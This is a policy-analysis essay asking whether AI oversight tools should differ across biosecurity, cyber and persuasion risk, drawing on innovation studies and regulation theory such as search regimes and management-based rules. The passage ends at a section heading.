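# Should AI oversight tools differ by risk domain? Biosecurity, cyber and persuasion compared

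## The question and the terms it uses

General-purpose AI systems, which write text and computer code on request, can help people do harm as well as good. A risk domain is an area of possible harm from AI with its own techniques, defenders and institutions. Three such domains are biosecurity (someone makes a dangerous pathogen or toxin), cyber (someone breaks into a computer system) and persuasion (someone changes what people believe or do, often without their noticing). Governments that want to oversee AI have to decide whether the same rules can work for all three.

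Existing safeguards differ across the three domains. Someone who wants synthetic DNA usually has to order it, and the supplier can compare the sequence with known dangerous ones before making it. An engineer can patch a flaw in a program, which protects every machine that installs the update from that attack. Persuasion by a chatbot has no comparable checkpoint. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists DNA screening and customer checks as ways to resist biological attacks, and vulnerability assessments and multi-factor login for cyberattacks. For manipulation it lists media literacy and the labelling of synthetic content, which rely mostly on the person being persuaded. The company that runs a chatbot could scan its output, but it would first need a definition of manipulation, and researchers disagree on one. It also cannot see copies of a freely downloadable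 model running on other people's machines.

The matching claim is that oversight instruments (tools that change or check behaviour, such as bans, tests and reporting duties) should differ between domains according to each domain's pace, coherence and maturity. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) make a similar argument in *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for US lawmakers. They expect an intervention to work better the more precisely policymakers identify the harm and the actor best placed to prevent it, and they think legislatures will need many AI-related laws rather than the single omnibus bill that press coverage suggests. But they match instruments to harms and actors, so someone could accept all of their advice and still doubt that pace or coherence should affect the choice of instrument.

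The rival view is that one framework can serve every domain. Its main support is a fact about the technology: the same model can troubleshoot a laboratory protocol, find a software flaw and argue about immigration. A duty on the developer reaches all of those uses at one point. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in late 2025, work roughly this way. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, and they face civil penalties if they don't. *Mapping AI Policy* describes the two laws as the beginnings of a de facto national standard for catastrophic AI risk. Critics of broad AI rules object to the unit itself. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026), a commentary on how to handle cyber and biological risks without heavy-handed control, complains that the debate treats AI as one object of governance when it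 is a system of layers. (Layers are not domains, though, so this objection gives the matching claim only partial help.)

The two positions partly overlap. A single law can require every developer to write a safety plan and still let the plan's biology chapter differ completely from its cyber chapter, and defenders of one framework can accept that without giving up their position. The matching claim is distinct only if it holds that the type of instrument should differ, for example compulsory screening by DNA suppliers for biosecurity, patching deadlines for cyber and liability for deceptive campaigns for persuasion. That stronger claim would be wrong if the domains were much alike in the relevant traits, or if they differed but the same instrument worked about equally well in each. It could also be right in principle but not worth applying, if the burden of running three regimes outweighed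 the benefit of a better fit.

### Pace, coherence and maturity

Pace is how quickly a domain's capabilities, methods or knowledge change. Coherence is how far the people working on a domain share questions, methods and measures. Both ideas have a history in innovation studies, where Andrea Bonaccorsi calls a research field's pattern of growth, diversity and dependence on complementary resources its search regime. Maturity is how far a domain has settled measures, professional norms and working institutions. Civil aviation is a mature domain, with engineers who work to numerical reliability targets and institutions that track even failures that hurt nobody. Bengio and colleagues point out that AI developers cannot yet offer such quantified assurance.

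Coherence and maturity do not always occur together. A handful of laboratories might agree on one test for a new danger while no inspector anywhere has the job of applying it. Persuasion research is coherent in its method, since most experiments ask people how far they agree with a statement before and after they encounter the AI's arguments, but it has no agreed line between manipulation and legitimate influence. Shared vocabulary alone is weak evidence of coherence. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of the standard tests that researchers use to measure AI safety, found that measures with the same familiar name often have incompatible definitions, use different kinds of judge and add up scores in different ways.

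Pace is the most ambiguous of the three terms, because it can refer to what attackers can do with AI, what researchers know about the risk, or what defenders and regulators can do about it. In biology, AI's abilities have advanced much faster than knowledge about their effects. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which o3, an OpenAI model, outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. A regulator would most like to know the uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with AI than people who use other resources. But an experiment on uplift in weapons work risks breaching national security law or the weapons conventions, and its results may be dangerous to publish, so researchers often measure harmless substitutes such as growing low-risk bacteria.

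Persuasion is nearly the reverse. Asking people for their opinions before and after a chat is legal and fairly cheap, and one experiment that Bengio and colleagues list had 76,977 participants. Researchers have therefore learned about short-run effects quickly, but defence has lagged. Labelling content as AI-generated, for example, has not proven effective at reducing manipulation. In cyber, the same advance can help both attackers and defenders, because a model that finds a flaw can help one side exploit it or the other patch it first.

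Knowing that cyber moves fast is not enough to choose an oversight tool, because each tool is affected by a different kind of change. A list of forbidden capabilities becomes outdated as attackers improve, as does a required test when researchers learn to measure better. A patching deadline is useful only to the extent that defenders can meet it.

### Fragmented knowledge and fragmented authority

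An example of fragmented knowledge, the opposite of coherence, comes from *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which compares two expert reports on AI and biological misuse, one by the US National Academies of Sciences and one by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The National Academies focused on biological design tools, such as software for engineering proteins, and judged them unable to produce pandemic-level pathogens autonomously. RAND focused on other parts of the field, and the two reports conveyed very different levels of urgency. They need not contradict each other, but officials who read only the first would have a different idea of how much to do, and how soon, from officials who read only the second.

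The same thing happens on a larger scale. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that AI safety and AI ethics researchers form largely separate networks, with 83.1% homophily (the tendency of members of a network to link to their own kind). This division runs across AI research as a whole, so it does not show that any one of the three domains is more fragmented than another.

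Fragmented authority is a different problem, in which responsibility for one risk is divided among many regulators, laws or countries. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) observes that federal documents on cybersecurity may call for several departments to coordinate without assigning responsibilities to any of them. It also reports that experts rated finance and insurance extremely vulnerable in 17 of 24 categories of AI risk, yet fewer than 30% of the documents addressing any risk area mention that sector. The paper suggests that agencies may be trying to avoid regulatory overlap, or may be cautious about their own technical limits. If the first explanation is right, a risk can go unaddressed because each agency leaves it to another.

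Fragmented knowledge and fragmented authority need different remedies. Common measures and shared studies help when knowledge is fragmented, and *AISafetyBenchExplorer* recommends a standard register that defines each measure. When authority is fragmented, someone has to name a lead agency or divide the duties explicitly. Neither remedy solves the other problem, since a merged agency would still have to decide what to measure, and even a perfect measure would leave open who must act on it. The remedies can also conflict. While experts still disagree about a risk, letting several jurisdictions try different rules has some value, and a single authority would end that experiment early.

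### The instruments

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort rules by the stage of an organisation's work that they regulate. A technology-based rule regulates the acting stage by prescribing a specific technique or action, such as requiring staff to log in with two forms of identification. A performance-based rule regulates the output stage by prescribing a result and leaving the means open, such as requiring a car to pass a crash test. A management-based rule regulates the planning stage by requiring organisations to analyse their own risks, plan against them and keep records.

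Coglianese and Lazer's leading example of management-based regulation is food safety. Inspectors cannot reliably detect microbes by looking at carcasses, so US rules from the 1990s require a meat processor to map its production line, pick the points where it can control contamination, set a limit for each point and record whether it stays within the limit. Inspectors can review the plan and the records, but the firm does not need their approval in advance. Coglianese and Lazer argue that this approach suits cases where firms vary widely and results are hard to monitor.

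Other instruments cut across that scheme:

- Disclosure obliges an organisation to reveal facts about its products or risks, as when a factory must publish its toxic emissions.
- Incident reporting obliges it to tell an authority when something has gone wrong, which SB 53 requires of large AI developers.
- Access limits restrict who can obtain a product or capability; some AI developers offer certain cybersecurity and biology products only to vetted organisations.
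- A standard is an agreed specification or procedure, often voluntary, such as the AI risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.
- Liability makes whoever caused a harm pay for it afterwards. A lawsuit against Clearview AI, which scraped billions of photographs to build a facial recognition database, ended in a $50 million settlement.

The categories overlap. Coglianese and Lazer count disclosure as an elementary management-based rule when it is meant to make managers attend to their own risks. A duty to publish a safety framework plausibly does that as well as informing the public.

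The instruments also differ in timing. Licensing and testing before release aim to prevent harm, incident reporting responds to it, and liability does some of both, since the prospect of paying damages changes behaviour beforehand. *Mapping AI Policy* favours prevention where harm is hard to reverse or arrives too fast for a response, and its examples span several domains, including physical injury, an attack on critical infrastructure and interference in an election. This complicates the matching claim, because some persuasion risks belong with biological risks when judged by reversibility, even if the two differ in pace or maturity.

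### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Law changes more slowly than technology, which legal scholars call the pacing problem. It leaves some activities under obsolete rules and others under none. Bengio and colleagues note that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years. Their example is a rule that requires extra risk management for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since learned to improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, which a training threshold does not count. The revision lag is the time between a rule becoming outdated and its replacement taking effect.

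The law professor Gary Marchant recommends soft law for AI, meaning guidelines, codes and other commitments that the state does not directly enforce. In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, he defends it modestly, as perhaps "the worst form of governance, except for all the others". Soft law does not in itself favour matching, and the pacing problem supports the matching claim only if the domains change at different speeds. If progress in AI determines the speed of change in all three, they share the problem, and one framework that officials can revise quickly would be a sensible response.

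The Collingridge dilemma would remain even if legislatures could act overnight. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued in 1980 that society can steer a technology in its early stages but does not yet know enough about the harm to justify doing so. By the time the harm is plain, people have built businesses and habits around the technology, and "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). His remedies include keeping several technical options open and preferring decisions that are easy to correct. This advice applies to any domain, so it fits the single-framework view.

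The dilemma seems more severe in some cases than in others, however. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article drawing mainly on environmental and safety cases, distinguishes knowing enough to manage a risk from being able to control it. When biologists began to recombine DNA in the early 1970s, experts could not say how dangerous the work was. But the research was publicly funded and confined to a small community, which made a moratorium possible while they studied the danger. The article finds risks harder to manage when they depend on how people use a technology and respond to it, because the causal paths are uncertain, monitoring is decentralised and controls affect personal liberty.

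Biological research and persuasion are near those two poles, but general theory of this kind gives the matching claim little support beyond that. Even this support calls for caution, because the article concedes that the DNA episode may have been luck. The control it describes also came from funders and laboratories, and would weaken if AI helped people do dangerous biology elsewhere.

### The kinds of evidence

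Several kinds of evidence can inform the choice between matched and uniform rules. *Advanced AI Governance*, a review of the research field, lists theory, abstract models, wargames and historical cases among the ways to learn about governing AI. Theories of innovation and regulation predict where an instrument should work. Observation can show whether the three domains differ in pace and coherence, and experiments can measure what AI adds to each risk. Histories of earlier rules describe what happened after they were adopted, but usually lack a comparison group. The texts of laws and company policies show how far supposedly uniform frameworks treat the domains alike.

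None of this evidence comes from a direct comparison of rules matched to each risk domain with uniform rules. Such a comparison would need similar jurisdictions, some with each kind of rules, and enough harmful incidents in each to count. But the same AI models operate across borders, countries' laws differ in many other ways, and biological catastrophes are too rare to compare. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence even on the smaller question of whether individual measures for making society more resilient work against AI-related harms.

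## Theory from innovation studies: why research fields respond differently to the same policy

Innovation studies is the branch of social science that examines how research and technology develop and how governments can influence them. Several of its scholars hold that the same policy can work well in one research field and badly in another because the fields develop differently. If they are right, and if risk domains resemble research fields, which is less certain, governments have a general reason to expect uniform AI rules to work better in some domains than in others.

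### The three dimensions of a search regime

Computer science, molecular biology and materials science all grew rapidly after the Second World War. A common explanation for how they differ from older sciences is outside pressure, such as society's demand for useful results. Bonaccorsi (2008), in *Search Regimes and the Industrial Dynamics of Science*, looks for the difference in the research itself and describes a field's search regime by three properties: how fast it grows, whether its lines of research converge or diverge, and what researchers need besides their own ideas.

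The newer sciences keep producing new subfields even after they mature. Bonaccorsi cites publication growth of 1% to 2% a year across all fields, compared with 8% to 14% in human genetics and nanotechnology. Single topics can grow explosively in any discipline, including physics, so disciplines differ mainly in how often new topics appear.

In a convergent field, each result is a premise for the next, and together they support one general conclusion. Particle physicists, for example, share a basic theory and test it with a few large experiments. In a divergent field, each result leads to several new hypotheses, which may grow into separate research programmes. Bonaccorsi calls the divergence strong if the hypotheses cannot all be true, and weak if they are merely far apart.

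Complementarity is the extent to which researchers depend on other people and resources. It can be technical (equipment), cognitive (other kinds of expertise) or institutional (other kinds of organisation). Particle physicists share huge machines that governments fund jointly, whereas nanotechnologists need medium-sized, general-purpose microscopes that one country or region can afford. In biomedicine, hospitals hold the data on patients and molecular biology laboratories hold the data on genes and proteins, so neither can easily link genes to disease on its own. Co-authorship reflects these differences. Among leading computer scientists, 17.8% of papers had both an academic and an industrial affiliation, compared with 7.5% in high energy physics. Physicists relied more on government laboratories and other research centres, which contributed to 40.7% of their papers.

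A government can help a convergent field by paying for the machine that everybody needs. In a divergent field, the same money would back one direction among dozens, and officials could not use the shared theory to choose because it is consistent with all of them. In *Explaining poor performance of European science*, Bonaccorsi (2007) reports that European science does poorly in fast-moving fields and in new fields with divergent search, and urges scholars to examine deep features of institutions rather than particular policies. In *European competitiveness in information technology and long-term scientific performance*, Bonaccorsi (2011) names some of the features that matter for information technology, none of which a programme copied from particle physics would supply: severe selection of scholars from a large pool, mobility of students and researchers, and strong links with the industries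 that use the results.

Growth corresponds roughly to pace in the matching claim, and convergence to coherence. Institutional complementarity has no clear counterpart among the claim's three traits, though it may matter just as much for oversight. A regulator can stop dangerous work that needs contributions from several kinds of organisation by intervening at any one of them, but has fewer places to intervene if one person with a laptop can do the work.

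### Why a field can diverge when its members agree on the basics

Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, associated diversity with the period before scientists settle on a shared framework, or paradigm. Once they have one, they ask much the same questions and use much the same methods. Bonaccorsi thinks this pattern doesn't hold for the newer sciences.

Modern scientists explain large things by their parts. For simple systems this reduces the number of theories, because one account of the parts covers many phenomena. In a complex system, behaviour also depends on how the parts are organised, so the parts limit what the whole can do but don't determine what it does. Scientists therefore have to add information at each level, from molecule to cell to organ to patient. At each level, several explanations may fit everything known about the level below, so agreement about the lower level doesn't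 rule any of them out.

Molecular biology is the main example. Early researchers hoped for a nearly one-to-one relation between genes and proteins, which would have let them trace a disease back to a piece of DNA. Later work showed that whether a cell uses a gene depends on where the gene sits in the genome, on other genes and on events in the life of the organism. Two cancer researchers can therefore accept the same molecular theory and still hold incompatible views about how a tumour develops, and researchers have developed dozens of specialised theories from the shared one.

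Divergence has a second source, which is that the newer sciences study things that scientists themselves make. A nanotechnologist can move atoms one by one, and has to build a structure to find out how it behaves. Each design is a new object to explain. Cheap computing has a similar effect in chemistry, where researchers can simulate large numbers of molecules that nobody has produced. (Software security may be the extreme case, since every new program is a new object with its own flaws.)

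This argument explains why a field might fail to converge for decades despite excellent research better than it predicts which fields will fail to. "Complex" covers systems with many variables, many layers or sensitivity to starting conditions, which includes almost anything outside basic physics, so the measurements are needed to tell fields apart.

### Counting words to measure diversity

Bonaccorsi used the words in paper titles and keywords from 1990 to 2001 to compare about 1,000 leading computer scientists with about 1,000 leading researchers in high energy physics. Each new word serves as a proxy for a new topic. The comparison relies mainly on three measures.

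The turnover ratio is the share of words in a given year that are new to the sample:

$$\text{turnover} = \frac{\text{words that appear in no earlier year of the sample}}{\text{all words that appear this year}}$$

The Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market, here measures how far a few words dominate the vocabulary. If $s_i$ is the percentage of all word use that goes to word $i$, then

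$$H = \sum_i s_i^2$$

Squaring gives the most common words extra weight, so $H$ is high when researchers keep using the same few terms.

The rank correlation compares the order of the most common words in two periods. The usual version, Spearman's, takes the difference $d_i$ between a word's rank in the first period and its rank in the second, for $n$ words:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

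It equals 1 if the order stays the same and is near 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

An invented example shows how they behave. Suppose researchers in two small fields each use 100 words a year:

| Field | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | quark 50, boson 20, gauge 15, decay 10, lattice 5 | quark 48, gauge 20, boson 15, decay 8, lattice 5, neutrino 4 |
| B | compiler 24, database 22, robot 20, network 18, logic 16 | robot 14, web 13, compiler 12, agent 11, network 10, database 9, cache 9, kernel 8, logic 7, query 7 |

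In field A, one of the six words in year 2 is new, a turnover of 17%. In field B, five of the ten are new, a turnover of 50%. The Herfindahl index for year 2 is 48² + 20² + 15² + 8² + 5² + 4² = 3,034 in field A and, calculated the same way, 1,054 in field B. The rank correlation covers the five words that each field used in both years. In field A, only "boson" and "gauge" swap places, so the squared rank differences add up to 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. In field B, they add up to 10, so ρ = 0.5.

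The real fields differ in the same direction on all three measures. New words made up 40% to 60% of the total in computer science and 20% to 25% in most years in high energy physics. The Herfindahl index was 8.3 in computer science and 43.4 in physics. Between the first and second halves of the 1990s, the rank correlation of the top 250 words was 0.49 in computer science and 0.79 in physics, where the 50 to 100 leading words at the start of the decade were still in the lead at the end.

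These numbers look decisive, but each of them has a problem.

Bonaccorsi calculated the Herfindahl index for the 250 most common words only, and those words account for similar shares of all word use in the two fields, 29.3% in physics and 26.5% in computer science. The fivefold gap between the fields' indices must therefore come from the very top of the list, where a single word with 6% of all uses would add 36 points. (This assumes that the index uses each word's percentage of all word use. If it used percentages of the top 250 alone, it could not fall below 40, and the figure for computer science is 8.3.) So physicists repeat a few words very often, but this is weaker evidence than it seems for the claim that they pursue fewer lines of research.

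Sample size is a more general worry, because the physics sample has 41,770 papers and the computer science sample has 9,062. A word counts as new only if no earlier paper in the sample used it, so a larger stock of earlier papers leaves fewer words that qualify. In field B, a search of more papers from year 1 might have turned up early uses of "web" and "agent", which would reduce measured turnover from 50% to 30% with no change in the field itself. Two things create some bias in the other direction. Large samples bring in more rare words, and Bonaccorsi dropped title words that occurred only once or twice, which probably removes more of the vocabulary from a small sample. Sample size also affects the rank correlation. Ranks based on few uses vary by chance, which would lower the figure for computer science even if nobody had changed topic.

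Milojević (2015), in *Quantifying the Cognitive Extent of Science*, shows how to avoid most of this. The share of different words in a text depends strongly on its length, so Milojević compares equal quotas of 10,000 title phrases, or roughly 3,000 articles. Applied to 20 million articles in physics, astronomy and biomedicine, the method showed that a field's range of concepts does not necessarily widen when it publishes more papers, so publication counts can mislead as a measure of pace. Milojević also counts phrases rather than single words, because a new concept often combines old terms. For example, "neural" and "network" could both be old words in the year that "neural network" was a new idea. *Freshness and Informativity Weighted Cognitive Extent*, a later paper on the same kind of measure, also notes that counts of single words miss the connections between them.

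The two groups of scientists were also selected differently, the computer scientists from a ranking by citations and the physicists from a list of the most productive authors. Prolific scientists may well return to the same topics more often, and in particle physics many of them sign the papers of the same large collaborations.

These problems probably don't account for the whole contrast, since the gap in turnover is about twofold and the three measures agree. Repeating the calculations on 9,062 randomly drawn physics papers would test this. But even a result free of these problems would cover only two disciplines, one of which Bonaccorsi picked as the model of an established science. It would show that search regimes can differ a lot, but not whether most pairs of fields differ enough to need different policies.

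### Three fields that all grew fast and diverged

*Emerging Search Regimes* (Heimeriks and Leydesdorff, 2011) compares biotechnology, genomics and nanotechnology from 1998 to 2008. Bonaccorsi's scheme would classify the three almost identically, as new sciences with rapid growth and divergent search. The paper examines whether they nevertheless developed differently at three levels: research (who works with whom, and where), science (which topics the journals cover) and society (how far companies and public laboratories take part).

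The three fields developed differently. Annual output grew by 56% in genomics, 60% in biotechnology and 131% in nanotechnology. Genomics began with the most agreement, as more than 30% of its papers in 1998 and 1999 had "gene" and "human" in the title, but that agreement faded quickly as the field grew, while biotechnologists came to share more words, such as "cell" and "protein". Genomics had the strongest need for collaboration, with about six authors per paper by 2008. Industry's share of contributions fell from 6.75% to 3.82% in nanotechnology but rose slightly in biotechnology.

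To connect the levels, Heimeriks and Leydesdorff use entropy, a measure of how evenly something spreads over categories. If $p_i$ is the share of category $i$, then

$$E = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

which is zero when everything falls into one category. From this they calculate the mutual information between countries and topics:

$$T = E(\text{country}) + E(\text{topic}) - E(\text{country, topic})$$

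$T$ is zero if researchers in every country spread their work over topics in the same way, and rises as countries specialise. Biotechnology had the highest values, so its topics seemed to depend most on where people worked. Nanotechnology had the greatest variety of topics, and they depended least on country, which suggests that newcomers almost anywhere could find something to contribute.

Sparse data also tend to inflate mutual information, because a country with a single paper appears to specialise completely in that paper's topic. The biotechnology set has 8,617 papers and the nanotechnology set has 84,044, so some of biotechnology's attachment to place may be an artefact of its smaller sample. Nanotechnology's annual output more than doubled over the decade, which would lower its values even without any real change. The differences in growth, authorship and industry participation do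 not have this problem, and they are enough to show that "fast and divergent" is too coarse a label.

Based on these results, Heimeriks and Leydesdorff reject one-size-fits-all policy frameworks and attempts to pick winners. Governments like to copy best practice from benchmarking studies, and they apply most instruments for governing science to nearly all fields, expecting the same effects. Heimeriks and Leydesdorff expect copying to fail because science is a complex adaptive system: researchers respond to local conditions, their results change the body of knowledge, and that changes what is worth doing next. They argue that genomics and nanotechnology need different policies, and that each policy should also address the links between research practice, published science and society, since a measure that works at one level can fail at another. Some regimes need international programmes,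 while others need regional ones.

This advice goes well beyond the data. The study describes how three fields developed but does not compare how they responded to the same policy. Its closest evidence comes from nanotechnology, where the research topics of universities, companies and public laboratories became less distinct during a surge of public funding between 2000 and 2003. That is only one field, and the timing is at best suggestive of an effect of funding. There is also a tension in the argument, because Heimeriks and Leydesdorff consider search regimes largely beyond government control. *The Post-Modern Research System* similarly holds that growing variety among researchers, sites and kinds of knowledge makes it harder for a state to impose its goals. If so, even a policy carefully matched to a field may disappoint for the same reasons as a uniform one.

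### Policy for different stages of maturity

A field also changes over time, so the right policy may depend on its stage more than on its subject. This is a central idea in research on innovation systems, the networks of firms, researchers, users and public bodies that develop a technology. In *Functions of innovation systems* (2007), Marko Hekkert and colleagues list seven functions such a system must perform: entrepreneurial activity, developing knowledge, spreading it, guiding the search, forming markets, mobilising resources and building legitimacy. Policymakers look for the function that is holding the technology back and work on it.

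Anna Bergek and colleagues proposed a similar scheme in 2008 and stressed that what counts as a good result depends on the phase. In a formative phase, when nobody knows which design will succeed, a system may be doing well if many firms are trying different things and selling very little, but the same sales would be a failure in a growth phase. Jochen Markard's work on technology life cycles (2020) adds phases of maturity and decline, when established firms, settled rules and eventually an orderly exit become important. Franco Malerba's work on sectoral systems (2002) supports the other side of the matching claim, since he argues that industries have lasting differences in their knowledge, actors and institutions.

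For AI oversight, the argument from stages would favour experiments and information-gathering in an immature domain and detailed standards in a mature one. But a technology and its oversight can differ in maturity. Phishing emails are an old technique, for example, but the institutions that deal with AI-written ones may still be new.

Some large-scale evidence suggests that research fields go through common stages. *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* (2022) analyses 1.5 million preprints in 175 fields of physics, mathematics, computer science, quantitative biology and quantitative finance. All of the fields follow the same rise-and-fall curve, with two parameters that in effect set when a field peaks and how quickly it rises and falls. Small interdisciplinary teams that combine distant ideas dominate early on, and large specialised teams dominate later.

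This pattern counts against the view that each field needs its own kind of policy. If fields go through the same phases at different speeds, a single framework could tie its requirements to the phase, with light reporting at first and binding standards once people agree on how to measure the risk. Biosecurity and persuasion would then face different requirements in any given year without needing separate regimes. However, a shared curve of output does not prove that fields respond alike to policy, and the data leave out most laboratory biology and nearly all research on persuasion.

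### From promoting research to restraining harm

The theory so far has concerned how to get more or better science. In *A Complexity-Theoretic Perspective on Innovation Policy*, Frenken criticises the usual justifications for innovation policy as too limited, but the proposed alternative also aims to promote innovation. Frenken argues that policy adds most when it leads to activities unrelated to existing ones. Such activities would alarm an official responsible for preventing misuse, because they are the kind that existing safeguards are least likely to cover.

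Using the theory to guide restraint rather than promotion changes its advice. A funder of a divergent field can succeed if only two of the ten directions it backs work out, whereas a defender who blocks nine routes of attack may still fail through the tenth. Divergence therefore makes promotion less efficient, but it can defeat restraint altogether, at least if attackers can choose among the routes. This might be a reason to prefer broad instruments that do not depend on knowing the route, such as liability or a duty on companies to analyse their own risks, over rules tailored closely to each domain.

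Adversaries add a further difficulty because they hide their work and study the rules to get around them. Researchers who dislike a funding rule may reword their proposals to fit it, but they still publish under their own names. Analysts cannot use word counts, patents or co-authorship to track what attackers are doing. Attackers may also succeed with a method that scientists lost interest in years ago, however fast the field has moved since.

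The theory applies better where oversight itself requires innovation. Someone has to develop screening software for DNA orders, tools that find and fix vulnerabilities, and ways to measure manipulation. These are research problems with cooperative participants, so it makes sense to ask whether the work is converging, what equipment it needs and which institutions have to cooperate. The theory of search regimes may therefore be more useful for deciding how governments should build defences than for deciding what they should prohibit.

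Even for ordinary science, there is little evidence that governance changes what researchers study. Gläser and Laudel (2016) reviewed the literature in *Governing Science* and concluded that little is known. The effect is hard to trace because the causal chain is long. A government changes a rule, universities and funders react, researchers' circumstances change, they choose somewhat different problems, and thousands of those choices add up to a shift in the field. Other influences act at every step. Quantitative studies of whole countries usually track publications and citations, which are poor measures of research content. Interviews can show why one laboratory changed direction, but not whether the field did.

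A Spanish case shows how easily people can misjudge a policy's effect. In 1989 Spain began to pay academics more if they published enough articles in international journals. Publications rose, and one group of researchers credited the bonus. A second group found that researchers ineligible for the bonus had increased their output in much the same way. It also found that the first group had dismissed other explanations, such as funding and international collaboration, without allowing for the delay before these affect the number of publications.

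The same type of policy sometimes produced different responses for reasons other than the research field. Gläser and Laudel describe a comparison of national priority programmes in Canada and the Netherlands. Dutch scientists used the money to expand their specialties in line with the priorities, whereas Canadians tended to treat it as substitute funding for work already under way. The original study attributed this to the Dutch research system's closer integration and spare funding. Matching oversight tools to risk domains would not address such differences between countries.

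The most relevant cases in the review concern restrictions on research. In 2001 the US government limited federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research to existing cell lines, but it did not restrict work funded from other sources. American research declined until 2003, then recovered between 2004 and 2007 thanks to elite universities with private funds and to international collaboration. French law instead required every researcher to get permission and to show that the work was likely to bring significant therapeutic advances and that no comparable alternative existed. French scientists could not get around the rule, and their research stayed smaller than Britain's and split into groups that did not collaborate.

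Pace and coherence cannot easily explain why scientists got around one restriction but not the other, since both applied to the same field in the same decade. Coverage is a better explanation, because the American rule governed one source of money while the French rule governed the activity. A comparison of so few countries is far from proof, but it suggests that officials should check how easily people can avoid an instrument before asking how well it fits the domain. The French experience also shows that a restriction can fragment a field by itself, so coherence is partly a result of policy and not just a condition policy must adapt to. The scientists in these cases were law-abiding and presumably complied more readily than criminals would.

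Limits on access can have a large effect too. Patent holders at first tightly controlled the use of certain genetically engineered mice. After agreements with the US National Institutes of Health relaxed those controls, follow-on research increased and became more diverse. This suggests that a regulator could slow dangerous work by restricting access, but the same restrictions would also hold back defensive research.

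Rules can determine which dangers researchers study. Gläser and Laudel recount a dispute over chlorinated chemicals, which US regulators required companies to test one at a time. Critics suspected that the whole class was harmful and called for research on it as a class, but they lost, partly because the chemical industry wanted to keep the existing approach. Tests of insecticides on honey bees had a similar gap: they measured lethal doses of single products but neglected the effects of low doses. An AI rule that requires a particular test could likewise draw researchers towards that test and away from harms it does not measure. This risk exists under one framework or three, but separate, narrow rules for each domain might make it worse, since nobody would be responsible for studying an attack that combined, say, a hacked laboratory with a campaign of deception.

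## Theory from regulation: which instruments suit varied, changing and hard-to-measure risks

Theories of innovation mostly explain how to get more science, while scholars of regulation start from the problem of getting an organisation to do something it has too little reason to do on its own. They choose instruments based on what officials can find out about that organisation, and at what cost. Some of the traits they consider resemble pace and maturity, but their reasoning often leads to one flexible instrument for very different risks, so it supports the matching claim less than its supporters might expect.

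### Planning, action or output

A rule can act on an organisation's planning, its actions or its outputs, and Coglianese and Lazer ask which of these reaches a given goal at the lowest cost. The choice matters because researching, writing and enforcing rules is expensive. If it were free, officials could do equally well by prescribing techniques in full detail and updating them after every invention, or by calculating the exact damage from each unit of pollution and taxing it. Firms usually know better than officials how to reduce a harm, but they lack the motive to do it or to share what they know.

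The choice then depends on two conditions. The first is whether officials can cheaply measure the result they care about, or something that closely tracks it, as when they calculate carbon emissions from the fuel a plant burns. The second is how similarly the firms operate and how stable their technology is over time.

| | Officials can measure results cheaply | Officials cannot measure results cheaply |
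|---|---|---|
| Firms are alike and their technology is stable | Technology-based or performance-based rule | Technology-based rule |
| Firms vary or their technology changes | Performance-based rule | Management-based rule |

Where regulators could either set a performance standard or prescribe a technique, the performance standard usually costs less because firms can look for a cheaper method. Where officials can't test results and no single technique would suit every firm, they require firms to plan. Coglianese and Lazer offer this as a guide, other things equal, and accept that good management may sometimes work better than a prescribed technique even in a uniform industry.

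Stability over time corresponds to pace in the matching claim, and the ability to measure results is a large part of maturity. The claim leaves out variety among firms, although this can determine which instrument is suitable. The table also puts variety and change in the same row, but the difference between them matters for AI. An industry of identical firms with a fast-changing technology needs rules that are revised often, whereas an unchanging industry of very different firms needs flexible rules, which could last for decades.

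A single problem can also need several instruments, because some parts may be easy to measure and others hard. In the 1990s the US Department of Agriculture made meat processors write hygiene plans and set limits on E. coli and Salmonella. On this reasoning, officials should match instruments to the parts of a problem, which may be much smaller than a domain such as biosecurity.

### Why a firm may prefer not to look

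A planning duty does little good if firms write plans and shelve them. Coglianese and Lazer model a firm that first decides whether to study a danger, at a cost of $C_p$, and then whether to carry out its plan, which will bring it a gain or loss of $M$. The firm learns $M$ only by doing the study, so it has to start from the expected value, $E(M)$. If it faces no penalties, it studies the danger only when

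$$E(M) - C_p > 0$$

and acts on the plan only when $M > 0$. The government can penalise firms that fail to plan, firms that fail to act, or both. If the expected penalty for not acting is $P_2$, the firm will act even at a loss, as long as $M > -P_2$.

A voluntary scheme may be enough when firms would profit from both planning and acting. If they would profit from acting but don't expect to recover the cost of planning, the government only has to compel them to plan. Massachusetts takes this approach with firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals, which must look for ways to use less but don't have to make the changes they identify. In one survey, about 80% of facilities reported making at least some of those changes anyway. Coglianese and Lazer think the most common case is probably that firms would profit from neither planning nor acting, as in food processing, where it is hard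 to trace contamination to a particular plant.

Enforcing action without enforcing planning can backfire. Suppose a study has a 10% chance of revealing a saving of 1 million dollars. Its expected value is 100,000 dollars, so the firm will pay for it if it costs less than that. If the study also has a 10% chance of revealing a safety measure that the government will force the firm to adopt at a cost of 2 million dollars, the expected value becomes 100,000 − 200,000 = −100,000 dollars. The firm does better by skipping the study, and the public loses both the saving and the safety measure.

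An AI law that required developers to fix every dangerous capability they found, but not to test for any, would create the same incentive not to test. This applies to hacking as much as to toxins, which is a reason to combine testing duties with safeguard duties in every domain.

### What happened with food, chemicals and toxic waste

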